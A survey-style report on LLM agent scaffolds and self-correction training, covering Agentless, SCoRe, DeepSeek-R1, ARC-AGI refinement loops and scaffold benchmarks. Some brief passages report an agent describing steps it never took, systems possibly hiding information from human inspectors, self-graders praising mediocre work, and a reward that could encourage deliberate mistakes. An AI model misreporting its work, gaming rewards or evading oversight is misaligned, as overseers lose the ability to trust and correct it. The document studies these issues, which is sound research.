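
1. The model reads the list of files and picks the most suspicious ones, with help from a text search. It then narrows these down to functions and finally to places to edit.
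2. The model writes 40 candidate fixes.
3. The model also writes tests that should reproduce the reported fault, and the program runs them on the original code to select one.
4. The program keeps the fixes that break the fewest existing tests, applies the new test, and takes a vote among the fixes that remain.

Xia and colleagues compared this with published results for other systems, including AutoCodeRover-v2, an open-source agent that, like Agentless, used GPT-4o.

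| System | Model | Choice of next step | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | GPT-4 Turbo | Model | 18.0% |
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Model | 23.0% |
| AutoCodeRover-v2 | GPT-4o | Model | 30.7% |
| Agentless | GPT-4o | Programmer | 32.0% |

Agentless had the highest score of any open-source system and cost $0.70 per issue, while SWE-agent cost $1.62 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $2.51 with GPT-4 Turbo. But SWE-agent used different models from Agentless, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the steps are chosen. With the same model, Agentless solved 96 issues and AutoCodeRover-v2 solved 92, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several commercial agents scored higher, up to 43.0%, though their makers had not released the code.

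Agentless also benefits from sampling, since it chooses among 40 candidate fixes, though its selection was far from perfect. The model wrote a test that reproduced the fault for 213 issues, but only 94 of those tests accepted the developers' own fix. To reduce the effect of faulty tests, the program ignores the new test if no candidate passes it.

Models from 2024 seem to have gained little from choosing their own steps on this kind of task, where the right order was known in advance. A fixed sequence cannot handle an issue that needs a different order, such as one where running the program is the only way to find the faulty file. Since then, developers have used both approaches. The coding agents in *SpecBench* could choose when to run their tests, while *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes a shift towards programs in which developers specify the possible steps and the model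 makes local decisions within them.

### Where the agency lies

Agentless doesn't meet the definition of an agent at the start of this section, because it never chooses what to do next. Yet *Agentic AI Software Engineers* (2025) lists it among software agents and calls it an AI software engineer, while acknowledging that Agentless has no autonomy. The disagreement is partly about words, but also about how much a scaffold can contribute.

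One side treats the whole program as the agent and the model as a component. *Scaffolded LLMs* adopts a 2023 definition by Beren Millidge, in which a scaffold surrounds a "core" model and links its calls. On this view, the system resembles a computer that works with text instead of numbers. The model is the processor, the prompt is the working memory, a store of notes is the disk, and the scaffold is the program. A processor can't run a payroll without software, and what a computer can do depends heavily on the software people write for it.

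Other writers also treat the model as part of a larger system. In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, Buckner suggests that a language model could do for such a system some of what inner speech does for people. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) treats agents as software that developers have to specify, design, test and maintain.

The analogy with a computer has an important weakness. A processor carries out each instruction exactly, so programmers can build programs from millions of them. But a model asked to summarise a page may leave out a figure that the next call needs, and such errors accumulate over a long run.

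The other side argues that a fixed cycle adds little if the model lacks the competence for the task. Telling a chess beginner to look at the board, think and then move doesn't produce a strong player, because skill lies mostly in which moves come to mind. Likewise, a loop can prompt a model for another action after a failure, but it can't supply the right diagnosis. An agent in the METR tests that misdiagnosed a fault in its own code as a problem with its credentials would have repeated the mistake however many rounds it had.

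Experiments support both sides because changing either the model or the scaffold changes the result. GPT-4 Turbo's score on SWE-bench Lite rose from 2.7% to 18.0% with a better scaffold. The score of one scaffold, SWE-agent, rose from 13.0% to 23.0% when the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 3 Opus. In Verma and colleagues' household tasks, Claude 3 Haiku produced no valid actions in the required format, while Claude 3 Opus solved more than half of the tasks with the same method.

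These results suggest that a scaffold can bring out abilities that a single call leaves unused, but only up to a limit that depends on the model. They don't show where that limit is, since someone may always find a better scaffold. Kinniment and colleagues warned that the failure of the four agents they tested did not put an upper bound on what GPT-4 or Claude could do, because other people might build better tools or train the models further.

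### Can people read an agent's reasoning?

Scaffolds seem to offer a safety advantage because their calls pass information to each other as ordinary text. A person can read the goal, the task list and the notes, and step in if something looks wrong. Yao and colleagues similarly claim that a person reading ReAct's output can tell which facts came from Wikipedia and which from the model, and can correct the agent's course by editing one of its thoughts. A single call that goes straight from question to answer leaves no such record.

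*Scaffolded LLMs* agrees that this is a benefit but lists several ways it could fail. Information might travel outside the channels that people inspect. A system might compress its notes until people can't follow them, or hide information deliberately. Words may also affect a model in ways no reader would guess. The essay's example is glitch tokens, strange strings that made some GPT-3 models respond unpredictably.

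A more basic objection is that the log contains only what passes between calls, while most of the reasoning may happen within them. If a scaffold prompts only for an action and the model returns "open cabinet 3", the log records the choice but not the reason. Prompting for a thought first adds a reason to the log, but the model may not have acted on it. If, as Verma and colleagues' experiment suggests, GPT-3.5 acts about as well after examples whose thoughts are empty stock phrases as after examples with sensible thoughts, the sensible thoughts may explain little about its actions. They also found that 40% of the actions GPT-3.5 Instruct took straight after a thought were invalid.

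The record of an agent's actions is more trustworthy than the record of its thoughts, because the program logs each command it runs and each result it receives, regardless of what the model writes about them. A reader could therefore catch the METR agent that described its steps without taking them, because the log would show no commands next to the descriptions. The reader still has to rely on the model's own account to find out why an agent took an action.

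## What changes when models are trained to revise?

Training can teach a model to revise without changing right answers to wrong ones, which prompting alone often failed to do. It can also move revision into the chain of thought, so that a single call contains drafts, checks and corrections. But much of what looks like self-correction in these models' output only confirms an answer they had already reached.

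### Why two attempts collapse into one

The obvious way to train revision is to have a model answer each problem twice and reward it when the second answer is right. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried this at Google DeepMind, training Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH problems. Both answers became more accurate during training, but the gap in accuracy between them did not grow. The model learned to give the best first answer it could and then change almost nothing.

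This can happen because the model gets the same reward for repeating a right answer as for fixing a wrong one, and on the training problems it can learn to answer correctly the first time. On a new problem that the model gets wrong at first, only fixing the answer would help, but training gives no extra reward for that.

Fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, led to a similar result. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini on pairs of its own attempts, with a wrong answer followed by a right one. In one version, they added pairs of two right answers so that the model would also learn to leave correct answers unchanged. That model scored 55.0% on both attempts, and its revisions didn't correct any wrong answers or make any right answers wrong.

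Another weakness of fixed examples is that their wrong answers come from the model as it was before training. As training went on, the model became better at correcting those old answers and worse at correcting its new ones.

The collapse also occurs outside mathematics. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) describes a model that writes code to reproduce charts. When trained with one method, the model repeated its first program in 63% of cases, and revision improved the average result by only 0.05%.

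### SCoRe

Kumar and colleagues called their remedy SCoRe. It trains the model in two stages:

1. The reward depends only on the second answer, and a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. The model can't earn more by improving its first attempt, so it has to learn to improve on ordinary attempts, mistakes included.
2. The reward covers both answers and includes a bonus for progress between them.

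Let r₁ and r₂ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Leaving aside a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, the reward in the second stage is

r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

where α is a positive number, ideally above 1. If α is 2, for illustration, a repaired answer earns 3, two right answers earn 2, two wrong answers earn 0 and a spoiled answer earns −1. Since a repair pays best, the bonus could conceivably teach the model to make a mistake first. There was no sign of this on MATH, where the first answer was right 60.0% of the time with or without the bonus.

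In one example, the model had to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It multiplied the numbers to get 192 and gave the remainder as 1. It was then told that there "might be an error", but not whether there was one. On the second attempt, it replaced the 8 with its remainder, 1, which reduced the product to 24 and led to the right answer, 3.

The table gives percentages of all problems. Kumar and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash for MATH and Gemini 1.0 Pro for HumanEval.

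| Model and test | First answer right | Second answer right | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, MATH | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Best fine-tuned model, MATH | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| SCoRe, MATH | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| Original model, HumanEval | 53.7 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| SCoRe, HumanEval | 52.4 | 64.6 | 15.2 | 3.0 |

On MATH, training changed the effect of revision from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4. Nearly all of that change came from the model turning fewer right answers into wrong ones. It did this to about 2% of its right answers, down from 30%, while the share of wrong answers it corrected rose only from about 10% to 14.5%. On HumanEval, the model did learn to correct more, fixing 25 of the 164 programs, up from 13, and it broke 5, down from 8.

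The original model is an easy baseline to beat, because training of any kind should help. When Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the model to give better single answers, it scored 61.8% on MATH with one call. SCoRe scored 64.4%, 2.6 points higher, but used two calls.

Revision worked better when combined with voting. With 32 responses per problem, voting among independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while sampling 16 answers, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5. This was an advance in 2024, because untrained revision had usually done worse than voting with the same number of responses. Kumar and colleagues trained only one round of revision, and later rounds may help less.

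### Revision within one call

By the end of 2024, OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train its o1 models to write a long chain of thought before answering. According to *Exstill* (2026), the models try different strategies there and recognise their own mistakes. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in much more detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by repeating these steps:

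1. The model receives a question, with a prompt to reason first and then answer, and writes 16 responses.
2. A program rewards each response for a right final answer, or for code that passes tests, and for using the required format.
3. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for the group. It then adjusts the parameters to make the better responses more likely and the worse ones less likely.

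The size of the adjustment depends on the response's *advantage*:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are right and, ignoring format, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The same advantage applies to every token in a response. If a right response contains a slip, the word "wait" and a correction, training reinforces all three without anyone having to label the correction. But uncorrected slips appear mostly in responses with wrong final answers, where training discourages them.

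R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Voting among several responses raised it to 86.7%. The responses grew much longer, and the model began to check its work and try other approaches. At one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. In the best-known example, the model stopped partway through an equation with nested square roots, wrote that it had reached an "aha moment", and started again.

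Training may have strengthened this habit rather than created it. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites another team's finding that some self-reflection was already present at epoch 0, before training had taken effect. The reflection also may not have caused the rise in accuracy. Rewarding the final answer has the same weakness as rewarding the second attempt, because a model earns as much for being right straight away as for making a mistake and fixing it.

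One call to a reasoning model can include revision, unlike one call to GPT-3.5, and the user can often choose how much reasoning to pay for. *Exstill* describes an effort setting on OpenAI's reasoning models that runs from none to max, and OpenAI bills the reasoning tokens as output. The number of calls is therefore a poor measure of how much revision took place, and a fair comparison has to count tokens.

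### How often later text changes the answer

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight reasoning models, ranging from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, did after they reached an answer. Each model wrote 3,427 responses to mathematics problems. A separate language model marked every place where a chain of thought arrived at a candidate answer. People checked 426 of these marks and judged 94% correct.

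Over 90% of the reflections between one candidate answer and the next either kept the same answer or changed it without affecting whether it was correct. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. These figures understate the benefit of reflection, because many candidates were already correct. The final answer's accuracy is a better measure. It was 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points higher than the first candidate's, and the text after the first candidate took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens. That is a lot of tokens for the gain, but Huang and colleagues' review prompts had lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

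The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. On hard problems, they spent more of their tokens reaching a first candidate answer. Kang and colleagues counted only what came after that answer, so their results leave out any mistakes the models corrected before it.

To find out why long chains of thought are useful in training, Kang and colleagues trained two small models to imitate chains cut off at the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. Each training set contained 28 million tokens. Models trained on the longest chains scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the difference, and later corrections for only 0.3. They suspect that chains with more reflection show several routes to the same answer, and that this teaches a model to solve problems rather than to correct itself.

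A model's answer may also be settled before the model writes it down. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, interrupted chains of thought after every sentence and made the model answer immediately. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the answer changed at some point in only 32% of cases. After the answer last changed, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average.

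The 32% is an average over very different tasks. The answer almost never changed when the task was to choose a tool, but it changed for about half of the multiple-choice questions. The 760 tokens are not entirely wasted, because the last change can be recognised only in hindsight. A program that stops the model early has to predict whether the answer will change again. The stopping rules that Datta and colleagues tested saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by 2%.

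Reflection can also fail after the model has flagged a problem. *FoE* (2026) studies how reasoning models handle errors when they write further solutions after their first. In 64.2% of cases, the model made a fake correction, changing the wording but keeping the faulty logic. In another 31.1%, it did not correct the error at all.

### Errors in the model's own text

A model may be able to correct an error and still leave it in place. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by planting the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. For instance, one model corrected the error and explained the sum when the user's message gave 1 + 1 as 3, but when its own reply began with the same statement, it ended the reply without correcting it.

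Tsui defined the *self-correction blind spot* as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A value of 0 means the model did equally well in both cases, and 1 means it never recovered from an error in its own reply. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 0.645. The errors ranged from trivial slips to faulty steps in longer solutions.

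For reasoning models, the blind spot was small, and they sometimes did better when the error was in their own text than when it was in someone else's. Part of the difference comes from their tendency to write words such as "Wait". Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of the errors planted in its replies with reasoning off and 89.4% with reasoning on. When Tsui added "Wait" after the error with reasoning still off, the model recovered from 79.3%.

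Tsui traced the habit to training data. In ordinary collections of example answers, the typical example contained no words that introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "hold on". In two large collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Fewer than 2% of the examples were about mathematics, but the model also improved on mathematical tests.

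The blind spot is probably much smaller in normal use, because Tsui chose the errors instead of using ones the models made themselves. When Tsui presented models' own errors as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The planted-error tests also include no correct answers, so they measure how often "Wait" leads to a correction but not how often it would make a correct answer wrong.

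These results suggest one reason a separate call might help an ordinary model. If the scaffold puts the draft into a new prompt, the model's own error is now in its input, like an error in someone else's text. Reasoning models have less to gain from this, since they had little or no blind spot.

### Training methods from 2026

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained models only to judge their own answers. The model solved mathematics problems, and a program marked its solutions. Chen and colleagues then showed the model equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and rewarded it for telling them apart. They compared this with ordinary training on right answers, using three sizes of Qwen2.5 and six mathematics tests.

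| Model size | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to judge | Tokens, trained to solve | Tokens, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

On average, models that learned to judge did about as well as models that learned to solve, and they needed fewer tokens. Chen and colleagues think a model that has learned to judge wastes less text on empty checks. However, the largest model did worse on some tests after learning to judge. On AIME 2025, it scored 11.7%, compared with 18.1% after learning to solve.

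Chen and colleagues also argue that learning to solve problems does not make a model a better judge. This holds for the two smaller models, since ordinary training barely changed or lowered their accuracy at judging another model's solutions. But ordinary training raised the 7B model's accuracy from 64.5% to 68.8%, almost as high as the 69.5% it reached after training as a judge.

*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) targets single steps instead of whole answers. In the first stage, the model learns to prefer a right next step to a wrong one. In the second, the text already contains the wrong step, and the model learns to prefer flagging the error and then giving the right step over continuing from the mistake. This stage uses 8,416 examples. The table shows average accuracy on four tests for four of the seven models. Step-DPO is the earlier method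 that the first stage follows.

| Model | Before training | Step-DPO | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 50.9% | 51.1% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 69.8% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.0% | 51.9% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.9% | 63.9% | 64.5% |

Across all seven models, the full method gained 2.3 points and Step-DPO alone gained 1.4, so learning to correct a step added about one point. The newer models gained less, possibly because they corrected themselves more often before this training.

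Agents have to recover from external failures, such as a tool that returns an error or no result. Dong and colleagues built Agent-Reflex for these cases. They collected 177,700 tool results, including 24,510 errors, which they sorted into eight types. They inserted such errors into 557 simulated services and had nine models attempt tasks there. An analysing model derived 1,170 recovery rules by comparing successful and failed runs of the same task.

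The next stage trains Qwen3-8B to follow these rules when they aren't in its prompt. The scaffold returns to the moment just before the first mistake, adds the relevant rule, and lets the model continue. If the model completes the task, the run becomes a training example with the rule removed. Other examples restart the task from the beginning or include a correction from a simulated user. Finally, the model undergoes reinforcement learning on a mixture of normal and faulty tool results.

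The trained model scored 58.6 on average across five tests of tool use, and 29.1 on AgentNoiseBench, which tests agents under faulty conditions. Dong and colleagues report that it beat comparable methods. The overall scores don't separate better recovery from better general tool use, since the model practised both.

### Gains on unfamiliar tasks

The gains carry over to new problems of a similar kind. A model trained with SCoRe to revise programs on MBPP also improved on HumanEval, although both benchmarks consist of short Python tasks. The step-level method, which used examples from GSM8K and MATH, raised the scores of all seven models by 0.4 to 8.1 points on 272 university problems in science and engineering. On problems from the Chinese university entrance exam, four models gained 3.7 to 10.9 points, while the other three hardly changed.

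There is less evidence for tasks further from those used in training. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero was weak at writing and at open questions, and added other kinds of training for the released model, R1. *Exstill* cites a 2025 result in which models trained for general reasoning got worse at financial problems.

Reinforcement learning can also fail to teach models to correct themselves in a language they reason poorly in. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tested such models on problems they had first got wrong in Korean and found no real self-correction after the training.

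Most of these methods need known answers during training. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) has a model learn from its own critiques, but uses the correct answers to decide which critiques to keep. This is an obstacle for tasks like essays and business plans, which usually have no correct answer to filter the critiques with. The gains were also limited for small models, and the paper warns that the training can make a model too ready to correct sound reasoning.

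### What a reasoning prompt still adds

Telling older models to "think step by step" was one of the simplest ways to get a better answer. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) measured how much this prompt still helped by comparing it with an instruction to answer without explanation. They asked eight models 198 difficult science questions, 25 times each.

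| Models | Change in average accuracy | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Five without built-in reasoning | +4.4 to +13.5 points | 35 to 600% |
| o3-mini | +2.9 points | 20 to 80% for all three reasoning models |
| o4-mini | +3.1 points | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3.3 points | |

For the reasoning models, the prompt added 10 to 20 seconds per question and made little difference to accuracy. The other models gained more, but a user would notice a smaller improvement than the one measured, because many of those models reason step by step unless told not to.

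The prompt could also make a model less consistent. With it, the share of questions answered correctly in all 25 trials fell by 17.2 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 13.1 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A user who asks once would occasionally get a wrong answer to a question that the model usually gets right.

Meincke and colleagues tested a short instruction on models from 2025 and earlier, but did not test critique prompts. Critique prompts may also have lost value, since critique helped the strongest model least in Stav and colleagues' more recent experiments. Asking a reasoning model for a critique can also start a new chain of thought, so the user may pay for the reasoning twice to gain a point or two.

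## How much does the scaffold still add to the models of 2026?

Recent models solve about as many coding problems with one established scaffold as with another, though the cost can differ a lot. On some other tasks, the scaffold still makes a very large difference. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, scored 62.7% on a set of puzzle games with one scaffold and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The scaffolds differed mainly in how much of the model's earlier work they carried from one call to the next.

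### The refinement loop on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, is a harder version of ARC-AGI's coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle typically shows three example pairs of input and output grids, and the solver has two attempts at the output for a new input grid. At least two people without special training solved each puzzle.

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, describe the *refinement loop* as the main development of that year. With a language model, it typically works as follows:

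1. The model proposes many programs that might turn each example input into its output.
2. The scaffold tries the programs on the examples and compares the results with the correct outputs.
3. The model receives the differences and revises the programs.
4. When a program gets every example right, the scaffold applies it to the new grid.

Suppose each example shows a red block that falls to the bottom of the grid. In the first two examples, the block starts three rows up, so the program "move the block down three rows" gets both right. In the third, it starts five rows up, and the program stops it two rows above the bottom. The model can then revise the program to "move the block down until it reaches the bottom". The programs may be in Python, as in a system by E. Pang, or in ordinary language, as in one by J. Berman.

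ARC puzzles suit this loop because their examples serve as a built-in verifier. But a program can pass all three examples and still give the wrong answer if the new grid has a ledge that should stop the block.

Poetiq built such a loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. ARC Prize (2025), the organisation that runs the test, verified that the loop raised the model's score from 31% to 54%. The best commercial model without an added loop, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. Gemini's 23-point gain is a better measure of what the loop added than the 16-point lead over Opus, which compares two different models. Poetiq reported that Opus 4.5 scored close to 54% inside the same loop, at about $60 per puzzle.

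The loop raised Gemini's cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31, a factor of 38. ARC Prize did not report how Gemini would have done if it had made 38 separate attempts and used the same examples to choose among them. The result therefore shows the combined effect of the loop and the extra spending, but not how much of that effect came from revising.

ARC Prize expected general-purpose loops of this kind to move "behind the API", into the provider's service. Something similar was already happening in the chain of thought. On one puzzle from the original ARC-AGI, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000. Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning on a puzzle included a remark that its solution might break one of the conditions, followed by a search for an alternative. A provider can also generate several samples before returning a single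 reply. So a newer model that does well in one call may no longer need the loop, or the user may be paying for a loop inside the product.

Training on ARC data is another possible explanation. During a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning. Those are the correct ARC colours, but the prompt contained only grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours. Chollet and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training, though they don't know how much it helped. A model that knows the usual kinds of rule may propose the right program at once, leaving nothing to refine. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 can't separate this effect from better reasoning or from revision inside the call.

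### Similar scores at different costs

A controlled test of scaffolds keeps the model and the tasks the same and changes only the program around the model. Vats and Golev (2026) ran such a test in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, using three open-source scaffolds, two models and 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. In these tasks, an agent works at a command line to fix bugs, build software or process data.

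| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus, solved | MiniMax M2.5, solved | Qwen, tokens per solved task | MiniMax, tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 | 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,000 | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |

The largest gap in success, 8 points, is only four tasks. The gap in tokens is about fortyfold, but part of it may come from differences in how the scaffolds count tokens. Goose's figure for Qwen is roughly 750 tokens per turn, while OpenCode's figure is about 26,000. Goose's figure is suspiciously low because an agent normally sends its instructions and the history again at every turn, and the instructions here included a playbook for four kinds of work. Vats and Golev used each scaffold's own count and list differences in counting among the likely reasons for the gap.

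The scaffolds also failed in different ways, and the pattern was similar for both models. Goose tended to stop without a solution when stuck. OpenHands more often submitted a plausible but wrong solution or used up its turns, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. Users can deal more easily with an agent that gives up than with one that delivers a faulty program, even if both have the same success rate.

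Customers often assume that a model works best with its vendor's scaffold. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, tested this by measuring success rates on private tasks that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Each model attempted 80 tasks twice with its vendor's scaffold and twice with deepagents, a scaffold that works with models from several vendors.

| Model and tasks | Vendor's scaffold | deepagents |
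|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, all 80 tasks | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| 61 tasks from company software | 37.7% | 46.7% |
| 19 programming contest problems | 84.2% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.5, all 80 tasks | 55.6% | 54.4% |
| 61 tasks from company software | 41.8% | 40.2% |
| 19 programming contest problems | 100% | 100% |

Neither vendor's scaffold had a clear advantage overall. The test could have missed a moderate one, since the 95% interval for Opus 4.8 runs from a 10-point deficit to a 7.5-point lead. The near tie for Opus combines large differences in opposite directions on different groups of tasks, and GPT-5.5 showed no similar pattern. Arjmandi chose these groups after seeing the results, and there were only 19 contest problems, so the pattern needs a fresh test.

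The scaffolds differed more clearly in speed. With Opus 4.8, the vendor's scaffold reached the 20-minute limit in 1 of 160 runs and deepagents reached it in 32. In 11 of those 32 runs, the program was already correct when time ran out, but the agent had not stopped. A test of success alone would not show this failure.

Arjmandi estimates that each solved task cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much with deepagents as with the vendor's scaffold for Opus, and 1.2 times as much for GPT-5.5. Many of the Opus runs have no record of token use, and the missing costs could make deepagents the cheaper option. An earlier version of the study also counted some tokens twice. Providers charge less for *cached* tokens, which are parts of a prompt they have stored from an earlier call. Only some scaffolds include these in their count of input tokens, but Arjmandi's software added them whenever it found them, so an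 input of 1,000 tokens that included 950 cached ones was counted as 1,950. Errors like this make cost comparisons between scaffolds less reliable than comparisons of success.

The largest of these experiments, in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), used 642 coding tasks, three open models and three scaffolds. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variance in success, differences between models 2.7%, and differences between scaffolds 0.3%.

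The 0.3% for scaffolds is less negligible than it sounds. If half of all runs succeed and the runs are split evenly between two scaffolds, a gap of d between their success rates explains d² of the variance. A 10-point gap would therefore explain only 1%, and 0.3% corresponds to a gap of about 5.5 points. By the same calculation, the 2.7% for models corresponds to 16 points. One visible exception to the small effect of scaffolds was a model called Inkling, which did 5.8 to 7.5 points worse with the scaffold Pi than with the other two.

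One of the three scaffolds, mini-swe-agent, gives the model only a command line and stops any command that runs longer than 30 seconds. The others have special tools for reading, searching and editing. Such tools helped GPT-4 Turbo considerably in SWE-agent in 2024, but newer models seem to need them much less. The choice of scaffold could still double token use, though. One of the models, Kimi K3, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with Pi and 2.6 million with mini-swe-agent.

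### Larger effects

Other recent studies report much bigger differences. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compares three scaffolds across five models on GAIA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, often with web searches or files. The researchers fixed their hypotheses in advance. Changing the scaffold moved a single model's score by up to 28 points, according to the summary in *Mingbird* (2026).

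Contrary to one hypothesis, the most capable of the Anthropic models gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder questions. On those questions, a scaffold with several agents also beat the simpler ReAct loop for Anthropic's models, but not for models from other companies. These results are evidence against the view that only weak models benefit from scaffolds.

Published coding scores seem to support that view. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects scores that developers reported for the same or closely related models in different scaffolds. The last column gives the share of the lower-scoring scaffold's failures that the higher-scoring one avoided.

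| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Gap in points | Failures avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 38.8% | 15.6 | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 53.6% | 20.0 | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 | 73.2% | 77.6% | 4.4 | 16% |
| GPT-5 variants | 72.8% | 80.0% | 7.2 | 26% |

The gap in points is much smaller for the newer models, but they also have far fewer failures left to fix. The share of failures avoided shows no clear trend. The comparison is rough because the developers ran their own tests and the rows for newer models mix versions. In a comparison using only Opus 4.5, a scaffold of about 100 lines scored 76.8% and a far more elaborate one 77.6%.

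Two scaffolds can also get the same score while solving different tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) gives an example from CORE-Bench, in which agents reproduce the results of published research from its code. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 82.1% of 39 tasks with each of two scaffolds, but on 12 tasks only one of the two runs succeeded. Every task was solved with at least one of the scaffolds tested.

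This doesn't show that each scaffold suits particular tasks, because two runs of the same scaffold would also disagree sometimes. If every task had the same 82.1% chance of success, two runs would disagree on 29% of tasks by chance, or 11 or 12 of the 39. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so repeated runs would disagree less often than that, but only an experiment with repeats could show how much less.

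*ReCreate* (2026) has the same problem on a larger scale. One model solved 184 software issues across five scaffolds, compared with 147 in the best single scaffold. It solved only 52 in all five. The researchers count the 37 extra issues as gains that a better scaffold could make, but five attempts with the best scaffold might have solved some of them too.

The small and large effects can both be real if a scaffold matters most when it lacks something the model needs. The established coding scaffolds all let a model run commands, edit files and read test results, so switching between them removes nothing essential. The older results that showed large effects often compared a loop with no loop. SWE-agent's largest gain, for example, was over a system in which the model could not run anything.

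Training probably matters too. Developers now train models to use a command line and recover from errors, which earlier scaffolds had to help with. GAIA questions draw on a wider mix of tools and sources, and a capable model may be able to use a plan or a second agent that would confuse a weaker one. This would fit the result for Anthropic's models, though the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

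### Anthropic's scaffold for long projects

A description that Anthropic published in March 2026 shows which parts of a scaffold one developer could remove as models improved. The scaffold built complete web applications over several hours, and its author, an Anthropic engineer, divided the work among three agents:

- The planner turned a request of one to four sentences into a full specification.
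- The generator wrote the application, one feature at a time, in stages called sprints.
- The evaluator used the running application in a browser, as a customer would, and reported faults.

Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as finished. In one project, the third sprint had 27 criteria. If the work fell below the threshold on any of the evaluator's measures, the sprint failed and the generator received a list of faults.

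The engineer separated the evaluator from the generator because agents that graded their own work tended to praise it even when it was mediocre. A separate evaluator was lenient too at first. It would find a real fault, decide the fault wasn't serious and approve the work. The engineer repeatedly read its logs for judgements he or she disagreed with and rewrote the prompt. Tuning the evaluator this way was easier than making the generator critical of its own work, but the evaluator still missed bugs in features it had not explored thoroughly.

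In one comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 had to build a program for making simple video games. Without the scaffold, it produced an application in which the game didn't respond to the keyboard. With the full scaffold, it produced a playable game, at more than 20 times the cost. Each setup was run only once, and the person who designed the scaffold judged the results. The comparison can't show which part of the scaffold made the difference, or whether several of the cheaper runs without it would have produced a working game.

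The engineer later removed parts of the scaffold as newer models came out. An earlier scaffold for Claude Sonnet 4.5 had regularly cleared the context and started a fresh agent with written notes, because the model tended to wrap up its work early when it seemed to be near its context limit, which the engineers called "context anxiety". Opus 4.5 hardly did this, so the new scaffold kept one session running and summarised older text automatically. With Opus 4.6, the engineer also removed the sprints, and the model worked coherently for more than two hours without them.

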